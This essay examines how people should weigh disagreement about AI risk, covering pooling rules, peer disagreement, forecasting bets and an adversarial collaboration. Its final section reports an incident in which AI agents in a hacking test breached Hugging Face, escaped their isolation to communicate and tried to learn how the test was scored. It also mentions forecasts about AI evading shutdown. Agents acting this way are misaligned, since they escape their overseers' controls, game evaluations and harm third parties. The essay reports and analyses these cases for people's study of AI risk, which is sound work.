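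A bystander who doesn't trust any single number can report the range and the result of each pooling rule. In the example, the range is 0.1% to 20%, the linear rule gives 10%, and the logarithmic rule gives 1.6%. This is enough to settle some decisions. A measure that would halve the risk is worth buying for 0.4 units even if the optimist's 0.1% is right. If it costs 150 units, even the pessimist's 20% doesn't justify it. At 20 units, the linear rule favours the measure and the logarithmic rule doesn't, so the bystander has to decide whether the two people are more like the two planes or the two engineers.

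## Whether the disputants should discount their own intuitions

Dai's suggestion that participants reason as bystanders is demanding. Suppose Goertzel feels 90% sure that a carefully raised AGI would be benevolent, Muehlhauser feels 10% sure, and a bystander would settle on 50%. Under his suggestion, both men should plan on 50%, even though that figure feels far off to each of them.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser could each object that they aren't in the position of a bystander, who can't see which of them has the better grounds. Each can examine his own grounds. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this entitles someone to favour their own opinion.

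### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people can't agree to disagree if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, have a common prior, and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. A common prior means that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Their opinions are common knowledge if each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Under these conditions their probabilities must be equal, even if they have never told each other their evidence.

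*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) illustrates the theorem with John and Mary, who each glimpse a car speeding away. To add numbers to the example, suppose the car is equally likely to be a Ford or a Chevy, and each witness is right 80% of the time. John thinks he saw a Ford and says he is 80% sure. Mary thinks she saw a Chevy, but she can tell from John's answer what he saw, and his glimpse is as reliable as hers, so she gives the Ford 50%. John works out from this that she saw a Chevy, and he moves to 50% too. If Mary were right 90% of the time instead, both would end up giving the Ford 31%.

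The proof also covers people with much more complicated information. Suppose it is common knowledge that John's estimate is X and Mary's is Y, and consider every possible situation in which this would be true. In each one, John's information justifies an estimate of X. Someone who shared their prior and knew only that one of these situations was real would therefore also estimate X. By the same reasoning about Mary, that person would estimate Y. Nobody can have two different estimates of the same thing, so X and Y must be equal.

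Cowen and Hanson report that similar results hold under weaker conditions. For example, if people slightly doubt each other's honesty, that justifies only a small difference of opinion. They also cite a result by Scott Aaronson that two Bayesians who exchange about a thousand bits have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10%. A thousand bits is about enough to store one long sentence of plain text, and Muehlhauser and Goertzel exchanged far more than that in four months of writing to each other.

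Real disputes are also too predictable. If John and Mary are using each other's opinions properly, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she just gave. But any reader of the 2012 dialogue could predict that Goertzel's next message would be more hopeful than Muehlhauser's last.

The common prior is the most important condition, since people with different priors can disagree indefinitely without breaking any law of probability. But if Hanson's argument about the origins of priors is right, they can't excuse their disagreement by pointing to their different priors without claiming that their own prior came from a better source.

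### Do people overrate themselves?

Cowen and Hanson think most disagreements persist because people believe they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Chance influences, such as a person's mood or how they first heard about a subject, lead people to different opinions, and they keep those opinions because they trust their own reasoning.

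Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because people break a standard they apply to others, even if they aren't lying. For example, we criticize a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, or a manager who trusts his own engineering judgement over that of better-qualified staff, even if he sincerely believes he is right.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare it is to meet this standard. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics meets it, and that each academic has a thousand long conversations with random colleagues. About ten pairs of these people should then have met, recognized each other and stopped disagreeing in this way. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps among cult members and fans, whose agreement has another explanation. They conclude that hardly anyone has good grounds for thinking they meet the standard.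 The calculation is less convincing than the surveys, because ten pairs among two million academics would be easy to miss.

Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception and disagreeing only with people who show more of them than you do. One commonly suggested sign is being unable to give arguments for a belief. That test gives both Goertzel and the institute reason to worry, but it also counts against the carpenter, whose feel for wood is reliable. Cowen and Hanson admit that people could easily emphasize whichever signs make their opponents look worse, and they offer no general method.

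Their argument is a good reason for both men to be less sure, but it doesn't tell them how far to move.

### Moving towards a peer

Philosophers have tried to answer this question for "epistemic peers", people you would have judged about as likely as you to be right before you knew you disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives philosopher David Christensen's example of two people in a group of friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If they have been equally good at this in the past, and neither is especially tired or drunk, Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

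This is the equal weight view, the best-known form of conciliation. Adam Elga, another philosopher who defends it, argues that the alternative has an absurd consequence. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges of horse races might watch a hundred close finishes without hearing any results. If one of them is 70% sure she is right whenever they disagree, then after many disagreements she will be almost certain that she has the better record and is therefore the better judge, even though she has learned nothing except that they disagreed.

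Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), argues that people should believe what their total evidence supports, including both the original evidence and everyone's opinions about it. Suppose the original evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it as supporting 70% and the other as supporting 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%. Kelly thinks it implausible that 80% becomes the reasonable answer just because two people made mistakes and then learned each other's answers.

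A defender of equal weight can reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician who makes a subtle error in a proof, and then hears from a capable colleague that the proof works, may reasonably believe that it does. The reply is right about what we can expect of the logician, but Kelly can still say that the proof is bad.

Kelly's view is hard for participants to use, because misreading the evidence usually feels just like reading it correctly. It also helps them most when the original evidence is strong. The arguments in the 2012 dialogue are weak, so even on Kelly's view the two men should move somewhat towards each other.

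### The independence requirement

Someone who wants to keep their opinion can try to show that the other person isn't a peer, but conciliationists restrict the grounds for doing so. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen (2011) says that conciliatory views rest partly on the requirement that you assess the other person independently of your initial reasoning about the disputed matter. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, which criticizes such views, explains that the requirement is meant to stop people from reasoning that because a claim is true, anyone who denies it must be wrong and can be ignored.

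Muehlhauser therefore can't count Goertzel's belief in a benevolent AGI as evidence that Goertzel is a bad judge of AGI, but he can count Goertzel's overconfidence about his dot-com company, because he can recognize that mistake without deciding whether a well-raised AGI would be benevolent. Goertzel can likewise count the institute's lack of experience building AI systems against its judgment, if he has an independent reason to think that experience helps.

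The requirement doesn't force anyone to take every opinion seriously. If your friend says that each person's share of a modest dinner is $280, you can be confident she is wrong. According to Elga, this is because you would have said beforehand that an answer you found ridiculous was probably wrong. But if she finds your answer equally ridiculous, and the two of you have been right about equally often in such cases, you no longer have this reason to favor your own answer. People on both sides of arguments about AI find the other side's view ridiculous.

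Kelly gives a more difficult example, in which someone who knows a great deal about the Holocaust meets a person who denies that it happened. If the first person must set aside all their evidence for it, they may have little reason left to dismiss the denier, but it would be outrageous for them to move halfway toward the denier's view. A conciliationist can answer that the denier shows their ignorance of history in other ways, but this works less well if the denier is otherwise knowledgeable.

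Elga discusses a dispute in which the requirement may give no answer. Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on the subject.

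Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, so it seems fairer to make them both set aside the whole group of questions. Elga answers that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes Beth a better judge of ethics depends on the ethical views Ann has set aside. The equal weight view therefore doesn't settle the larger dispute for her.

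Muehlhauser and Goertzel have a similar problem. In *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, Dai quotes Goertzel's list of their disagreements, which includes the Scary Idea, the importance of optimization for intelligence, and whether intelligent systems tend towards the same goals. Muehlhauser can discount Goertzel's intuition on the first because he thinks Goertzel is wrong about the other two, and Goertzel can discount Muehlhauser's for the same reason. If they set aside all three and compare their backgrounds instead, they still can't easily agree on whose is the better guide, because that depends partly on their views about optimization.

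But the two men shared more starting points than Ann and Beth. Elga accepts that people with this much in common may have to give each other's opinions significant weight.

Being unable to rank each other as judges wouldn't entitle the disputants to ignore each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to not knowing which of two people is heavier. They almost certainly don't weigh the same, but anyone who has to act without knowing more should treat them as if they did. A disputant with no independent reason to think they are the better judge should therefore treat the other person much like a peer. This is more persuasive than Elga's position, because being unable to say who is the better judge can't justify staying nearly certain.

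### Epistemic modesty and its critics

Epistemic modesty is roughly the idea that evidence of an error in your own thinking should make you less sure of your conclusion. Conciliatory views say you should give ground whenever able people disagree with you. Christensen discusses an awkward problem for these views in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013). Many philosophers reject them, so anyone who holds one must also give ground on whether it is right. Justin (2025), in *more hope for conciliationism*, says that the view has received largely negative attention.

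This doesn't show that conciliationism is false. If you think about something for ten minutes, then learn that a thousand better-informed people have independently reached the opposite conclusion after long study, you should clearly change your mind. Christensen points out that even the rule that you should do so would require you to abandon it if a thousand such people rejected it. He admitted to the philosophy interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in conciliationism than it allows.

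Yudkowsky objects to modesty for a more practical reason. It can stop people from acting when they can see that experts are wrong. His main example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economics bloggers, he became confident that the bank was making mistakes that cost trillions of dollars. The bank later changed its leadership and adopted the policies he favoured, and he cited the economic growth that followed as confirmation.

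If outsiders always deferred to central bankers, they would never catch a mistake like this. But the example doesn't show that people should trust a private intuition against everyone else's. Yudkowsky was siding with some economists against others, and a modest person can do that too if there are independent reasons to trust those economists more. The growth could also have had other causes, and we can't infer from one success, which he chose himself, how often he is wrong when he overrules experts.

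The best reply in defense of modesty is that people who wrongly think they have seen through the experts feel the same as those who really have. If only one in ten people who think this is right, each should start by assuming a one-in-ten chance of being right, then look for evidence that they are an exception. Yudkowsky's best reply is that some people do have such evidence, and a rule that made them ignore it would waste what they know.

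### A model that is hard to pass on

Some disputants claim to have evidence for their intuitions that they can't easily share. Yudkowsky has defended his views on advanced AI by saying they come from a deep understanding of how powerful minds work, which other people find hard to learn from his explanations. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told him that his early writing about self-improving AI relied too much on a powerful abstraction and gave too little weight to how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

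In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi wanted Yudkowsky to explain how he had built his intuitions. Shimi wanted a first-hand account of the method rather than general philosophy of science, so that other researchers could find its weaknesses. He also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to blame the misunderstanding on other people's modest epistemology.

Ngo doubted that this would help much. He thought researchers develop good intuitions by working on many concrete problems, and that trying to agree on general principles first has a very poor record. If Yudkowsky can tell why proposed solutions to AI safety problems fail, his judgments of particular proposals could teach other people to do the same.

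Shimi's request is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky. Ngo himself pointed out that researchers in this field lack signals that they are going in the right direction. Someone who studies a hundred of Yudkowsky's judgments may learn to predict the next one without learning whether they are correct. An account of how he formed them would at least let others check whether he had learned from anything that could have proved him wrong.

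Philosophers have had much the same argument about private evidence. Peter van Inwagen suggests that someone may have an insight they can't communicate, so another person's disagreement needn't show that the first person is mistaken. Richard Feldman answers with an example of two people looking out of a window at a college lawn. One clearly sees the dean standing there, and the other, whose eyesight is just as good, sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, but Feldman thinks both should become much less sure whether the dean is there.

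Yudkowsky's years of thought are not enough to favor his intuition over Goertzel's, because Goertzel also has years of experience that he can't fully put into words. To keep most of his confidence, each needs a reason to think his hidden evidence is better than the other's, such as a record of surprising predictions that came from it.

### Reporting, believing and acting

A participant who accepts all this should still tell people their original view, because other people need it.

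Suppose ten researchers estimate a risk, one after another. The first says 80%. Each of the others would say 20% on their own, but the second averages this with the first estimate and says 50%. The third averages 80%, 50% and their own 20%, and also says 50%. If everyone continues like this, a bystander hears one 80% and nine 50%s, which average 53%, while the average of their original opinions is 26%. The other nine were trying to be modest, but by averaging in the estimates they had heard, they counted the first opinion repeatedly and hid their own.

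Disputants could avoid having opinions counted twice by reporting two numbers. Goertzel could say that a well-raised AGI seems 90% likely to be benevolent judging by his own intuition alone, and that he believes 50% after allowing for people who disagree. Bystanders can combine the first number with other people's, and use the second to see whether he takes those people seriously. If he reports only the second and they average it with Muehlhauser's 10%, they count Muehlhauser's opinion twice, because the 50% already allows for it.

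The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doubts based on disagreement concern what people should believe, not which ideas they should defend or research. A research community can gain from people working on ideas they think are probably wrong.

For example, suppose ten researchers agree that exactly one of two approaches to a problem is right, and that the first has an 80% chance of being the right one. Anyone who works on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose the first approach, the group has about an 80% chance of success. If four of them switch to the second, the chance rises to 97.5%. The group does better when those four work on an approach they think is probably wrong.

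People may find it hard to spend years on a project they think has a 20% chance of succeeding. Cowen and Hanson mention the argument that scientists who are unreasonably optimistic about their projects may work harder and so advance knowledge more. This optimism can help the community even though it makes the scientist's stated probability less accurate. But a scientist who understands why a project with a 20% chance can be worth pursuing has a reason to continue without the optimism.

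This defence of unpopular projects assumes that failure does little harm beyond wasting time. In the discussion of his post, Dai asked whether Goertzel should keep trying to build OpenCog if his intuitions were better than the institute's, but not by much. He has a good case for continuing as long as the system is too weak to do serious harm, since it might work and others will learn something if it doesn't. But if he came close to switching on a superhuman machine, a mistake would harm everyone. He should then use the adjusted probability that the machine isn't benevolent, which is 50% in the example, rather than the 10% he intuitively assigns.

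### Sotala's procedure

Kaj Sotala and his friend never settled their disagreement about models. They traced at least five disputes to it, explained roughly where their intuitions came from, and decided to wait and see who was right. Sotala also lowered his confidence in his view because he thought she had probably been right more often when they disagreed.

People can't always wait, and Sotala gives the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about the Singularity as an example. For such cases he suggests a procedure, though he isn't sure how well it would work:

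1. Both people state their intuitions and accept that each probably contains a good deal of truth.
2. They write down how likely they think it is that their own intuition is the more correct one, then lower the figure because the other person has also spent years forming theirs.
3. They spend a few weeks considering what may have led each of them to their view, and gather evidence for both.
4. They examine each piece of evidence from both points of view, starting with the other person's half of the time.
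5. They write everything down and discuss it with each other at regular intervals.

Sotala thinks two people can reach opposite intuitions from the same evidence if they encounter it in a different order, so changing the starting point is sensible. But it only helps if they can see a case as the other person would. Muehlhauser, for example, could hardly have used Goertzel's idea of harmony with the Cosmos to interpret anything.

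It is also easier to start by assuming that both sides are partly right when the question is how widely two generalizations apply. Muehlhauser could be right about AGIs that people build carelessly, and Goertzel about AGIs that people raise well. That would be real progress, but they would still disagree about whether a good upbringing is enough to make a superhuman machine safe.

Sotala says both people must be willing to go through a genuine crisis of faith. A commenter on Dai's post recalled that discussion after the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate had focused on how people become emotionally attached to ideas and make them part of their identities. Disputants this attached to their views might agree to the procedure and then, without noticing, look harder for flaws in the other side's evidence than in their own.

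The third step is probably the hardest for a dispute about superhuman AI. Sotala and his friend could examine hundreds of existing models and see how easily people had adapted them to special cases. Muehlhauser and Goertzel could gather cases about children, animals and existing software, but they would have to agree on what each case implied about a much more intelligent machine. If they didn't, they could spend several weeks gathering cases and end up with more disagreements than they started with.

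## Finding partial tests when no decisive test exists

People with rival views about superhuman AI may expect different things from systems that exist now or will exist soon. If they follow Sotala's procedure, they could avoid some arguments about what a case implies by agreeing on this before anyone has seen the result.

The two sides can find these differences by breaking their arguments into smaller claims. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The factual and causal premises are the most likely to yield predictions. For example, researchers can check whether a system trained to pursue one goal keeps it after further training on something else, but no experiment will settle whether Goertzel's definition of intelligence is better than Muehlhauser's.

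Each side then states how probable a particular observation is if its own view is right. By Bayes' rule, a bystander who sees the observation should update like this:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, given view A) / P(observation, given view B)

The odds are those of view A against view B, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose Muehlhauser gives a 60% chance that a carefully trained system will try to get around a new restriction, and Goertzel gives 20%. If the system tries, the ratio is 60/20, or 3, and a bystander who trusted them equally should raise the probability of Muehlhauser's view from 50% to 75%. If it doesn't try, the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, and the bystander should lower that probability to 33%. If both men had said 60%, the result wouldn't help the bystander choose between their views, however alarming it was.

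### The mathematics forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They found one question to bet on, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

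AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The terms of the bet were somewhat open to argument, because Yudkowsky originally spoke of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required the AI to exist before the contest. One commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. According to a later comment, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

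The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or two to one for Yudkowsky. A bystander who trusted the two men equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, and the bystander would have moved to only 52% for Christiano. Christiano called the doubling "1 bit of epistemic credit".

A commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's odds was far too much and would have multiplied them by about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed that a doubling was unreasonable as advice to observers. He said neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the contest, and a bet between two people who have each thought for a few hours is an imperfect test of their general views.

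Suppose each man's number has only a one-in-ten chance of following from his general view, and that otherwise either view would have led to 12%. The probability of a gold medal is then 12.4% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.6% on Christiano's. The ratio between them falls to 1.07, close to the commenter's figure, and a gold medal raises the bystander's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 52%.

The result also doesn't make Yudkowsky's forecast a good one, since he too thought gold was unlikely. A likelihood ratio only compares views people have put forward, and one commenter's forecast of 30% beats Yudkowsky's by almost two to one and Christiano's by nearly four to one.

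Christiano wrote down in advance how an AI winning a gold medal would change his other beliefs. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. He should then lower both probabilities slightly if no AI wins, because a person's present probability should equal the average of what they expect to believe later, weighted by how likely each result is. With an 8% chance of a gold medal, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen from 30% to about 28% if no AI won. People who say that one result would greatly strengthen their view, but that its absence would mean nothing, are usually breaking this rule.

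Both of Christiano's updates are about how fast AI will develop. He warned that the bet would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Neither his updates nor his warning addressed whether AI would be hostile. Like other results about capabilities, a gold medal was about equally likely on Goertzel's view and the institute's. Faster progress may still increase the danger by leaving less time for safety work.

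Even on the pace of progress, bets like this one produce evidence slowly. If Yudkowsky's view is right and the questions are independent, a bystander starting from even odds would need about 85 such questions, on average, to become 95% confident in his view. Most would come out "no" and count slightly against it. If one person said 80% and the other 20%, about four questions would be enough. Christiano wanted a larger set of bets, but the two couldn't find many clear disagreements that would resolve in time.

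Yudkowsky named some events he thought were likelier in Christiano's future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years or less at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, and that paying him just before the end would be unsatisfying.

### An adversarial collaboration

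The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic search in April and May 2023, after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to bring participants' views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, a kind of study in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

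The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

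Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the political response to AI as the reason, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react.

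Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Pairs of opponents met by video every two weeks and summarized each other's positions. In a final survey, each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Whether a few people would survive wasn't the main disagreement either, since the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

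The participants also searched for cruxes, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example of a nearly perfect one. Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it has happened and will then almost agree about extinction.

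The group and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, but none was nearly that good. These are the median forecasts for five of the events they considered, all with deadlines around 2030.

| Event | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
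| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators such as METR would find dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected it to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. The groups' median forecasts would stay far apart either way, at 25% and 1% if evaluators find the abilities and at about 23% and 0.1% if they don't. A sceptic who was wrong about these abilities could still doubt that an AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

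A bystander can learn more from this crux than the participants would. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1 if evaluators make it. Someone who began at even odds between the groups would then put 96% on the concerned group, or 43% if evaluators don't make the finding. This assumes that the group that is more accurate about AI in 2030 is also more accurate about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues leave that open, and the tournament's early results give little support for it, so a sensible bystander would move much less.

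By contrast, both groups put the chance of solving alignment at 5%, so the outcome can't show a bystander which group is the better judge. But a solution would cut the concerned group's risk estimate from 25% to 2%, which would remove most of the disagreement. People looking for partial tests should decide whether they want to find out who is right or to reach agreement, because a question can be good for one purpose and useless for the other.

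The mathematics question supports what Christiano said about his bet. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel problems than the concerned group did, and neither group would have become much more worried if it happened. Some other popular topics mattered even less. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate after learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year, or that the government required tests of AI systems before release.

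The sceptics' low starting point limited how far they could expect any question to move them. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also looked for "red flags", unlikely events that would cause a large change. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, thirteen times the original figure.

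For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics looked to superforecasters and the concerned group to alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone identify the evidence, and a group could be slow to respond to it if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first.

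### Disagreements about how the world works

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Both groups also thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median forecast was that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450.

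Much of the dispute was about speed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. Both starting points are reference classes and have the difficulties that come with them. No single event before 2030 was likely to overturn either.

The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, the commenter said, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

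Another commenter answered that the concerned group has little choice but to make a long argument. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why, which will take several steps. The first commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. They added that failing to persuade a group with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign for an argument.

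The last point is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% during the tournament, and people chosen for being unpersuaded tend to stay that way. The same applies to the concerned group, who were chosen because the researchers expected their estimates to be above 10%. With only 22 participants from the two extremes, the project can't show how people with moderate views would respond to the same discussions.

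Explaining the arguments again seems unlikely to settle a dispute like this. A better plan is to test the outlook on subjects where answers arrive sooner. For example, researchers could measure how much people trust long theoretical arguments about economics or medicine, then check whether those with more trust make more accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute lists a study of this kind among its ideas for further work. If people who trust such arguments did worse on every other subject, the concerned group would need to explain why AI is an exception.

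The institute was also building a tree of conditional forecasts from AI experts, to find the events that would reveal the most about the risk. Most of the collaboration's own questions run until 2030.

### When rivals expect the same next few years

Rivals who look for a near-term test may find almost nothing to bet on. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, one author from each piece spent two days at a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none.

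In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Many depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. The two sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Neither side expected it before 2029, although the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

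All of them thought that AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also would not have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A bystander therefore can't use a new benchmark record or an embarrassing failure to choose between them, though people often cite such events as proof that one side is winning.

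The remaining differences are large. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think AI needs slow feedback from the real world to become reliable. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, but Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI can manage much of the risk, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the claims that control is enough and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress.

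Both sides have at least said what would count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. Suppose the *AI 2027* side gives strong AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other side gives it 5%. Its arrival by then would favour the first side by 12 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 2.4 to 1. This would be an excellent test, but bystanders can't safely wait for the result.

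Earlier signs are harder to define. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said that he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is useful because it has a date, but people could easily argue about what "fairly general" means, or whether an assistant that fails one time in twenty counts as working. The two sides said they were developing measures that would distinguish their predicted futures early, which is what a reader of the joint statement asked for.

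The statement also shows that people can agree on some decisions before they settle the main question. Both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and no AI control over critical systems. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. A bystander who only has to decide about these measures doesn't need to know which side is right.

### Children, animals and AI agents

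The most relevant tests for Goertzel's dispute with the institute concern behaviour. A commenter in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* proposed studying existing AIs, animals and well-raised humans so that the results could guide people's intuitions.

Children are a poor test. Goertzel would expect most well-raised children to become decent adults, but so would Muehlhauser, because children inherit human brains, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A hand-raised wolf would be a more useful test, since it would combine a careful upbringing with a different kind of mind. But wolves and humans are both social mammals, and either man could say that an AI is too different from both.

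AI systems are the closest match, and since 2012 they have become able to act as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Another commenter in the 2012 thread asked people to explain how their arguments applied to real systems, such as self-driving cars and search engines, and to show that some system improved itself in alarming ways, even narrow ones. Those systems offered few chances to see an AI choose its own methods, but today's agents offer many.

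In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident in August. METR found that large numbers of agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

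The institute's side could say it expected something like this, since Muehlhauser had argued that an AGI would look for ways around its programmers' rules. But he was talking about superhuman AGI and gave no probability for weaker systems.

Goertzel's side could answer that his hopes were for an AGI that people raise with care, and that training an agent to get high scores is very different. He could also point out that the agents' task was hacking, so they took an assignment too far rather than turning against people. His claim that intelligent systems abandon stupid goals applied only to systems free to revise their goals, and these agents may not have been free to do so.

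Narayanan and Kapoor could blame inadequate controls and ask for better ones, while the *AI 2027* side could say that controls are already failing against systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Neither reply is absurd. Nobody in the 2012 dialogue recorded a probability for such an incident, so a bystander has to guess the likelihood ratio. A reasonable guess is that it favours the institute only slightly.

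The incident counts more heavily against anyone who thought AI systems would never do harm unless a person told them to. It is also the sort of real demonstration that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted. The fourth question in the table, about developers disabling an AI that had sought power, comes close to describing the incident. The concerned group gave that event 30% and the sceptics 5%, so a clear "yes" would favour the concerned group by six to one. But people would first have to decide whether trying to learn how a test is scored counts as seeking power, and whether containing a group of agents counts as disabling the system.

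Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that people may give different conditional forecasts because they picture different events when they imagine an AI resisting shutdown. Those who expect dangerous AI may picture it defying a powerful government, while those who don't may picture something that satisfies the wording only on a technicality.

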